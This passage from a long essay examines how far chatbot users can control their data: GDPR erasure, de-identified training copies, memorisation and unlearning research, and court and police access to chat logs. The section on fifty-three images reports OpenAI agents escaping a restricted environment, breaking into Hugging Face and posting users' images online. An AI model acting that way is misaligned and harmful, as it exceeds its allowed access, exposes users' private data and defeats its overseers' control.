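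The hospital in the earlier example could not undo a published study when a patient withdrew her file, but it had to stop using the file. OpenAI's rule on training copies does not require the company to stop using them.

### The right to erasure

European law gives users more control over their data than the settings menu does. Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data if, for example, it no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. They can also demand erasure if they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains, or if they object under Article 21 and the organisation has no overriding reason to keep using the data. There are exceptions, including for legal claims and freedom of expression. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and it must pass the request on to anyone it gave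 the data to unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

OpenAI's legal basis for training is legitimate interests, so the driver has no consent to withdraw. She can instead object to the training and then ask for erasure, though she can erase the log faster with a click. Erasing the training copy is harder because, under Article 11, an organisation that can no longer identify someone does not have to gather extra information just to comply with the regulation. The rights of access, correction and erasure then lapse unless the person supplies information that lets the organisation find the record.

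She could supply the text of her message, and a search of the training set might well find it, since few other people have written the same sentences. But she deleted the conversation on day 20 and may no longer have the wording. OpenAI has also promised to keep de-identified data de-identified and not to try to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. The promise is sensible, but it gives the company a reason not to look for her message.

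If the copy were anonymous, none of this would matter much, because nobody could connect it with her. The problem arises when OpenAI has unlinked the copy from her account but left enough in the text to identify her. A colleague at the bus depot could then recognise her from it, even though OpenAI's deletion software could not match it to her.

### The fifty-three images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting websites. The agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's training data, according to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026). The company had stored the images on its servers in anonymised form.

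After OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI began searching its records for similar behaviour, and the disclosure came out of that search. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the image leaks happened before OpenAI added new safeguards in response to the break-in. OpenAI said of the leak, "This is not an appropriate use of this data". In *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, Mills (2026) calls it the first publicly known example of the company's agents mishandling user data.

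The agents posted the images as unlisted links, so a stranger would have needed the address to see one. OpenAI persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of them and said it was still working on the rest. It declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the people in them were real, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether 53 is the number of images or the number of users, each of whom might have uploaded several.

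The Brussels Times wrote that the users "had agreed" to training, while Mills wrote that they had not opted out. Both were describing the same setting, which is on by default. Mills's wording is more accurate, since some of these users had probably never seen the setting.

The images had been through OpenAI's usual de-identification, and Constantin reports that the company said it could not link them back to accounts. This gave users some protection, since anyone who opened one of the links would have seen a picture without an account name. But the protection depends on the picture, because a face can identify someone without a name, and a street sign or work badge may too. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the process might not remove all personal information. The National Law Review's *OpenAI’s New Privacy Filter* (2026) had noted a similar problem with text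 in April, when it said that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

De-identification also left OpenAI unable to warn the users whose pictures its agents had posted, although it did notify dozens of organisations whose websites the agents might have harmed. European law generally requires an organisation to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, but accepts a public announcement where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI's statement worked roughly like such an announcement, but ChatGPT users could learn from it only that one of the pictures might be theirs. They also could not withdraw their other pictures from the training set, because OpenAI has no way to find those either.

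Hiding users' identities therefore also prevents them from receiving notice and from withdrawing. A developer could avoid this by giving each training copy a random code and keeping the list that matches codes to accounts on a separate, well-guarded system. Under the GDPR this is pseudonymisation, and the result is still personal data. However, a thief could steal the list, or a court could demand it. For a spreadsheet question, permanently cutting the link to the account is probably better. The choice is less clear for the driver's message, because the text may identify her anyway, and she would then be unable to withdraw it.

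The EDPB lists two measures developers could take that go beyond what the GDPR requires. A developer could honour erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. It could also let people report that a model has repeated or memorised their data, so that its engineers can reproduce the problem and try to correct it.

### What the weights retain

The images leaked from a stored copy, an ordinary file that an engineer can open or delete. A model's weights are harder to inspect, because a researcher cannot search them for a sentence and has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the model has stored it.

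*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a passage from the training data as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. The passage is extracted only when someone gets the model to reproduce it in its output, so a model can memorise a passage that nobody ever extracts.

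The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in turn, given everything before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model writes a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one half has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of writing all 50. Yet probabilities that high for every token of a stranger's private message would suggest that the model had been trained on the message.

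To decide what counts as unusually high, Cooper and colleagues compare a passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. If the passage scores higher than nearly all of these controls, they conclude that the model memorised it. With N controls, the chance of a false alarm can be read from

p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

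so that if none of 999 controls reaches the passage's score, p is one in a thousand.

Comparing training text with unseen text corrects mistakes in both directions. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, on passages of ten tokens, it reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as text from its training data. Studies that count every short match therefore exaggerate memorisation. With longer passages from books, the mistake was to undercount it. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, they found that 50-token passages could count as memorised at probability thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The lowest threshold corresponds to an average probability of only about 29% per token. Even at the highest, a program making a billion attempts a second would need about 32,000 years on average to produce the passage once.

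A failed attempt to extract a passage from a model is no evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test can show memorisation but never rule it out, so OpenAI could not use such a test to assure the driver that her message had left no trace. But a trace that would take 32,000 years to surface does no harm if people can only type questions into the service.

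Language models have leaked text they memorised from their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the early work, in which researchers recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some rare and sensitive, and later showed that the amount grows with model size and with how often a text is repeated in the training data. The first well-known experiment, published in 2021, recovered text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including contact details. In 2023, researchers recovered training data from ChatGPT.

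Newer and larger models still memorise training text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as well established that some leading commercial models memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted text. The amount is smaller as a share of all training data, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The estimates vary widely partly because memorisation is uneven. A model sees a famous song many times because it appears on thousands of websites, while the driver's message appears only once.

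Models also reproduce much less training text in ordinary use than when someone deliberately tries to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose complete training data are public, so they could check every output against the source. When they gave the models everyday sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 replies consisted entirely of a training passage of 50 tokens or more. When they tried to make the models reproduce training text, the figure was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as under a deliberate attempt, but most of that was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

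Developers had made one of the three models by training another of them further on mostly Danish text. This reduced long verbatim reproduction of the original training data only modestly, so a user can't count on a model to lose old messages as its developer continues to train it.

None of these experiments used private conversations as training data, and results for conversations may differ. Developers often use conversations late in training, when they adjust an already capable model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. OpenAI (2025) places user feedback at this stage. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily repeat examples from this later training, and *TRAP* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates than others. In *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026),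 a small model trained on the raw text of 1,000 customer-service dialogues frequently reproduced customers' preferences, such as their price range and favourite food. Training on artificial dialogues that kept only the structure of the service reduced this.

*Hubble* (2025) planted chats in the training data of models built for the study. The models memorised the chats but could not connect them with a description of the person who had written them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models were small, with one billion and eight billion weights, so the result may not hold for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

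The risk also differs from person to person. TRAP describes an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack that tried to tell whose scans were in the training data barely beat chance overall. But it succeeded almost every time for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. The driver can learn little about her own risk from an average leak rate, because a woman bus driver with a seizure in a small town is an unusual case whose risk may be far from the average.

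Developers try to limit memorisation. OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data and trains its models not to repeat what they have learned from it. Other methods change the training itself. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the weights. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four countermeasures and found that they reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The evidence suggests that a stranger is unlikely to receive the driver's message from a chatbot. The driver was at greater risk from the training set, where the agents found the images.

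### Taking one message out of a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular data from a model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang gave the field its usual definition in 2015. Under this definition, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch without that data. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different weights.

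A looser version asks only that the two distributions be close. For every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. When they are small, someone who inspects the finished model can hardly tell whether the developer removed S or never used it.

Retraining from scratch fully meets the definition, but it costs as much as the original training, and a developer that did it for every deletion request would never finish.

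Sharded training can remove a person's data with less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote. When somebody asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model trained on their data. Bourtoule and colleagues, who proposed this in 2021, removed single examples between about 2.5 and 4.6 times as fast as by full retraining on two simpler tasks, and about 1.4 times as fast on a harder image-classification task. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 people ask for deletion at once and their data are spread at random, about 13 of the 20 models need retraining. A large language model also gets much of its ability from the quantity of text it is trained on, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of that text would be a poor substitute.

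Most research on language models therefore uses approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve everything else. The results have been mixed at best. Shi and colleagues tested eight such methods on books and news articles in their benchmark *MUSE* (2024). Most of the methods reduced verbatim repetition to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage, and they performed poorly when removals were large or requests came one after another. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), found that models treated with methods designed to preserve their usefulness still retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that lets them run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that the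 methods had hidden much of the material rather than removed it.

A review of unlearning research in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) concludes that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods are poorly understood, and that most proofs concern models far simpler than a neural network. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) argues that existing methods are inconsistent with the field's definition of unlearning.

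Even perfect unlearning may not give people what they expect from deletion. Suppose a bus company publishes the average number of sick days its ten drivers took, which is six. One driver withdraws her data, and the company publishes the new average for the other nine, which is four. Anyone who has seen both averages can work out that she took 24 days, though neither average reveals this alone. The second is exactly what the company would have published if she had never taken part. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that perfect retraining determines what the outputs are, whereas a definition of privacy has to limit what they reveal.

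Deletion can also expose the data of people who stay. If the company published the median, someone who had contributed invented records could withdraw them one by one, and the median would move from one real driver's figure to the next. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct essentially all the training data from any system that meets a definition of unlearning satisfied by perfect retraining. These tasks do not include chatbots, and the attacker would need to see the model before and after each change. Still, a developer that offered to unlearn on request would have to guard against this.

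Cooper and a different group of coauthors objected more broadly in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that deletion law was written for databases, where removing a record removes the information. A model that has never seen the driver's message might still describe someone like her by combining other things it learned. A filter that blocks certain outputs may satisfy a complainant but leaves the weights unchanged. Lawmakers who ask for unlearning might want information removed from the model or kept out of its outputs, and no single technique does both.

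The law may, however, require less than computer scientists suppose. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) holds that an organisation can satisfy the right to be forgotten by anonymising the data instead of removing their influence on the model, since anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. This is right if the anonymisation succeeds. A model can learn from thousands of conversations that people worry about telling their employers about a seizure, without learning anything about any one of those people. But it is doubtful that the driver's message could be successfully anonymised.

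None of these techniques can help the driver, though, until somebody finds the copy of her conversation. They all start from S, the data to forget, and OpenAI has separated her conversation from her account.

If the developer could find the driver's conversation, the most practical remedy would be to drop it from the training sets before training the next model from scratch. Developers replace their models often, and the withdrawal would be complete once the developer retired the old model. The driver would wait months, which is slow compared with the 30 days for a log but much better than never. This would not work if the developer built the new model by training an older one further, since the starting weights would already have been trained on the conversation.

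### Whether weights contain personal data

The right to erasure applies to a model only if its weights contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that large language models do not store any. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens, mostly fragments of words, and keeps only mathematical relations between them, and that no token or weight carries information about a particular person. On this view, people could demand access or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The authority accepted that developers must obey the GDPR during training, but thought that a breach then would not make later use of the model unlawful.

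The argument that a model contains no personal data because it consists of numbers would also imply that a compressed photograph contains no portrait. What matters is whether someone can get the portrait back. The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had recovered personal details from models, but did not think this enough to make the model itself personal data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* rejects the idea that whether a model contains memorised text depends on whether anyone has looked, comparing it to Schrödinger's cat.

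In December 2024 the EDPB took a middle position that is less favourable to developers. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights, and that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and should decide case by case on the developer's evidence.

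This test fits the research fairly well, because it depends on the likelihood of recovery and disregards memorised text that nobody could extract. Cooper and colleagues' passages with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ would presumably pass it. Proving that a model passes is difficult, however, because a developer has to show that extraction is unlikely by any reasonable method, including methods that researchers may discover later, and a failed attempt shows very little. The opinion does not bind courts, but national regulators must take "utmost account" of it, so the Hamburg paper has little practical weight.

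A German copyright case has since addressed whether a model's weights contain the text it was trained on. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights of OpenAI's models and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models held them only as probabilities. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this reproduction. The judgment was not final when the court announced it.

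A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs in its training data, because the model did not store them. The Munich judges had seen the lyrics in a model's output, while the London court considered whether a model that stores no copies can itself be an infringing copy. Both rulings are consistent with the view that a model contains some of its training data but not all of it.

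Neither case decides anything about privacy, and lyrics are the easiest example a claimant could choose. But if a court can find that a model's weights contain a song, it becomes hard to maintain that they could never contain a person's address. The driver would have trouble getting evidence. GEMA could ask ChatGPT for a famous song and compare the answer with the published text, but she would have to get the model to reproduce a message that occurred once in an enormous training set.

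An amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, signed in September 2024 and in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. A consumer's right to deletion can therefore in principle extend to a model, but the amendment does not explain how a company should delete one person from it. The Act also exempts de-identified information if the business publicly commits to keep it in that form and not to re-identify it. OpenAI's promise follows this wording closely, so even in California the driver's rights may not cover the training copy.

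### Orders to delete a whole model

If a regulator cannot remove one person's data from a model, it can order the company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission has done this several times. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete its facial recognition models under a 2023 settlement.

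The closest parallel to a chatbot is Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The company told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the Commission, it kept those photos indefinitely and used other users' photos to develop facial recognition software. The 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models it had developed from users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, described this as making the company forfeit the fruits of its deception.

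Chopra's reasoning does not depend on the dispute about weights. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone's face was still in Everalbum's models, because the order was meant to take away what the company had gained by breaking its word. The rationale resembles the one behind Bloustein's complaint about people who mind being "used". It also limits the remedy to cases with a broken promise or some other violation. OpenAI discloses that it keeps de-identified copies after deletion, so a user who dislikes the rule cannot accuse the company of hiding it. None of these orders concerned a large language model, and if a few conversations were used unlawfully, destroying a model that many millions of people use would be hard to defend as proportionate.

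The EDPB's approach is more graduated. A regulator that finds unlawful training may impose a fine, restrict the use of the data for a time, or order the developer to erase the part of the data set used unlawfully. The regulator should consider erasing the whole data set or the model only if partial erasure is impossible, and it should first ask whether retraining would be enough. If a second company deploys the model, regulators should check whether it made a proper effort to find out how the developer had trained it. A developer that trained unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous may keep using it, because the GDPR no longer applies to the model, although a regulator can still punish the original breach. The European and American remedies differ most on this point, since Everalbum would have had to delete its models even if they had been anonymous.

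Regulators achieve more when they act before training. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. After discussions with the Commission, the companies committed not to do so. The Commission called such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users and held that it does not comply with the GDPR. It also told the companies that they may not train on health and other sensitive data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and some have made commitments on this too.

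Those commitments protect people without requiring them to find a setting or meet a deadline. The ban on private communications would cover the driver if she emailed her sister about the seizure and an agent had access to her inbox. It does not mention the same words typed directly into a chatbot, for which the Commission reminded people of their right to opt out.

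## When courts, police and safety teams override a user's choice

Suppose the bus driver deletes her question about the seizure before OpenAI has copied it for training. She has done everything a user can do, and under the fourth condition of control, her decision must also bind the company and anyone who gets the chat from it. But the company cannot honour her decision if a judge has ordered it to keep the chat, and developers reserve the right to override a user's decision when their software flags a conversation as dangerous.

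### The logs in the *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Other news organisations have since joined the case, and book authors have brought similar claims. The newspapers want to show that ChatGPT gave users passages from their articles, and the evidence is in those users' conversations.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would normally erase. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that this included temporary chats and the output of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, rejected OpenAI's objection. According to *NYT to start searching deleted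 ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that the user agreement already allowed the company to retain data for a legal process. Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to oppose the order. OpenAI kept copies of the chats that users deleted that summer, although the chats disappeared from their screens.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to store most of the chats it had already set aside, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn other lawyers that litigants could still demand the stored chats.

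Meanwhile the two sides argued over how many logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the newspaper's first demand at 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes what followed. By July 2025 the plaintiffs wanted 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and they accepted. In October it proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, reasoning that chats with no connection to any newspaper could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, ruling that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

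OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out business, education and API customers, but the listed exclusions do not include consumers who had switched off training.

Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought three safeguards protected them well enough. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with it. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant material.

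Sampling makes any one chat unlikely to be selected, but someone with many chats may well have at least one in the sample. If OpenAI held 30 billion logs, each had a 1 in 1,500 chance of selection. A heavy user with 1,500 chats in those two years would have had about a 63% chance that at least one was selected. De-identification would do little for the driver, because her message identifies her even without her name. She would depend on the protective order, but she could hardly complain if someone breached it, because she would not know that the plaintiffs had her chat.

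On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they are more likely to contain copied text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". They report that the parties were to discuss safeguards for users' privacy in a confidential settlement conference, which no user could attend.

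The same order made OpenAI hand over parts of its president's journal. Journals were Warren and Brandeis's favourite example of a private document, but they are not immune from court orders either. However, OpenAI's lawyers knew about the demand and could contest it on his behalf.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data. A lawyer for the *Daily News* told the Associated Press that the company had been "hiding and destroying evidence" (*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, ABC News, 2026). Whether or not they are true, such accusations give every developer a reason to keep logs longer, because deleting them quickly can look suspicious later. Rijo's *OpenAI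 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for the court to rule on whether it could decide the case without a trial.

### What users gave voluntarily

OpenAI's appeal relied on a 2010 decision about wiretap recordings in an insider-trading case. Stein replied that the privacy interests in that case were far greater, because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed the company's right to keep them.

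Warren and Brandeis also distinguished willing sitters from people photographed in secret, but only because they thought contract and confidence already protected the sitter. Stein treated the willing participant as having a weaker complaint.

The 1890 rule that consent ends the right does not support Stein's reasoning either, because the driver told OpenAI about her seizure only to get an answer. Her right still might not have stopped the order, because lawyers who examine a chat under a protective order are not publishing it, and Warren and Brandeis did not want the right to interfere with what people say in court.

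Courts also sometimes need to override a user's choice. Suppose the driver has another seizure at the wheel and a passenger loses a leg. He sues, and the chat would show that she knew of the danger. If the court had to honor her deletion of the chat, she could destroy his best evidence. But as a party to the lawsuit, she would know about the demand for her chats, and her lawyer could ask the judge to limit it to the one relevant conversation. The people in the 20 million sample had no part in the copyright dispute and had no such opportunity.

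### From wiretaps to location records

The Fourth Amendment may also limit police access to users' chats. It forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires officers to get a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. These protections apply only to a "search" or "seizure", and for much of the past century the Supreme Court has debated what counts as a search when someone else holds the information.

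In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had not conducted a search when they tapped the telephones of a Seattle bootlegging ring, since they had neither entered anyone's property nor taken any object. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented, arguing that the Constitution gave Americans "the right to be let alone" by the government. He and Warren had quoted that phrase from the judge Thomas Cooley in their 1890 article, where the threat came from newspapers and photographers rather than the state. Brandeis also predicted that the government would one day reproduce papers in court "without removing papers from secret drawers", much as it now can by serving a warrant on a cloud company.

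The Court accepted his view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth. It held that recording the caller was a search even though nobody had entered the booth. In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan set out the test that courts still use, which is whether the person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

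The third-party doctrine limits that test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents had obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given them to the banks, whose employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. It reasoned that by revealing his affairs to someone else, he took the risk that they would tell the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialled from his home telephone.

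Read broadly, the third-party doctrine would remove constitutional protection from almost everything people do online. The Supreme Court first limited it for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of the location records that mobile phone companies collect. The Court called these records far more revealing than cheques and found that people do not really "share" them, since hardly anyone can live a normal life without a phone.

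On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Location History, an optional Google feature that recorded his position about every two minutes. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. She wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Obtaining two hours of records was enough to count as a search. She called Brandeis's *Olmstead* dissent "famed and vindicated".

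Six justices agreed with the outcome, but only five joined Kagan's opinion. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, would have gone further and dropped the third-party doctrine, which he thought the Court had never persuasively justified. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant had been valid.

### Bank record or private letter

A chat should arguably be treated like a bank record because the user sends it to a company whose staff may open it in the ordinary course of business. It may not matter that software does nearly all the reading, since in *Smith* the Court refused to reach a different result merely because the telephone company had replaced its human operators with automatic equipment. Fallon reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google search records.

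A chat also differs from a mailed letter because the same company carries the message and answers it. Someone who writes to a friend has always risked that the friend will show the letter to the police.

The Supreme Court held in 1878, however, that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, even though the writer has handed it to the government's postal service. *Katz* protected what the caller said, although the telephone company could have listened in, and *Smith* denied protection only to the numbers dialed. A federal appeals court applied this distinction to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), which Suarez and Mieczkowski consider the strongest precedent for chats. They also cite a 2023 decision in which Colorado's highest court found a privacy interest in search histories under the state's constitution. A prompt usually reveals more than a search, since people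 explain their circumstances and motives to a chatbot in whole sentences.

*Chatrie* strengthens the argument that the Constitution protects users' chats. Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal and to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. She also noted that Google used the records to improve its apps, but that did not weaken Chatrie's claim. The government would therefore find it harder to argue that users lose constitutional protection because a developer trains on their chats.

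The argument that the company is the letter's recipient is harder to answer. Kagan described shared information as what a person wants a third party to see or use, and the driver did want ChatGPT to use her question. But she wanted an answer from software, and it would be odd to say she confided in OpenAI's staff. Before *Chatrie*, speakers on a panel reported by the law firm Perkins Coie had argued that *Carpenter* already protected chatbot conversations because they are so comprehensive and sensitive. The letter now seems the better comparison for police access, although *Chatrie* concerned location records and three justices dissented. One of them, Samuel Alito, wrote that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In May 2026, a month before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*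 (2026) found that no federal court appeared to have decided the question for chat histories.

Investigators seem to be getting warrants for users' conversations because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires them for some stored messages. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre at Stanford Law School, analysed a federal agent's affidavit and concluded that the government regards ChatGPT prompts and replies as the contents of electronic communications under the Act.

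In September 2025 federal agents were looking for a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over the name, account details and internet addresses of the user who had that exchange. This was a reverse warrant, which uses known information to identify an unknown person.

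That warrant was probably narrow, since few people can have asked the same question and received the same answer. A request for every user in a county who asked about driving after a seizure would be much broader. It might help the police find a hit-and-run driver, but it would also give them the names of everyone else who was worried about their health. Stanford CIS (2025) asked how OpenAI would respond to a demand that matched many accounts, given its policy that a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts.

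Even if courts treated chats like letters, the police could read the driver's chat without her consent once they had convinced a judge to issue a warrant. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a securities-fraud defendant who argued that it would expose his defence. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

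### Telling a chatbot what one would tell a lawyer

Privilege protects some communications, most famously those between clients and their lawyers, even from a warrant. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York apparently became the first in the country to consider whether privilege could cover conversations with a chatbot.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned that he was the target of an investigation. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who had not told him to use Claude. FBI agents found 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. Nothing he did in his Anthropic account would have affected those copies.

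On 17 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney–client privilege did not apply to Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not an attorney and that Heppner had not consulted it to obtain legal advice, which Claude says it cannot give. He also held that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collects users' messages and Claude's replies, trains on them and may disclose them to others, including government authorities. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own.

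Rakoff cited Stein's January order to support the claim that AI users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform. That claim is broader than Stein's ruling required. Stein was comparing chats with secret wiretaps, and he upheld the order under review partly because it came with safeguards.

The point about training is also shaky. Rakoff cited a policy dated February 2025, and until late that summer Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. He does not mention in his ruling whether Heppner had agreed. If the confidentiality of a chat depends on the developer's terms, the user's choice in the settings should at least count.

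Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the outcome but think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, they write, and lawyers store privileged files there without losing protection. They cite a 2024 appeals court decision that Google's terms did not eliminate a man's reasonable expectation that his emails were private from the government. They also worry about clients who cannot afford a human interpreter, at $50 to $150 an hour, and use an AI translator to talk to their lawyers. Defenders of the ruling argue, for example in a commentary from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, that a chatbot acts as a conversation partner, so telling it a secret amounts to telling someone else.

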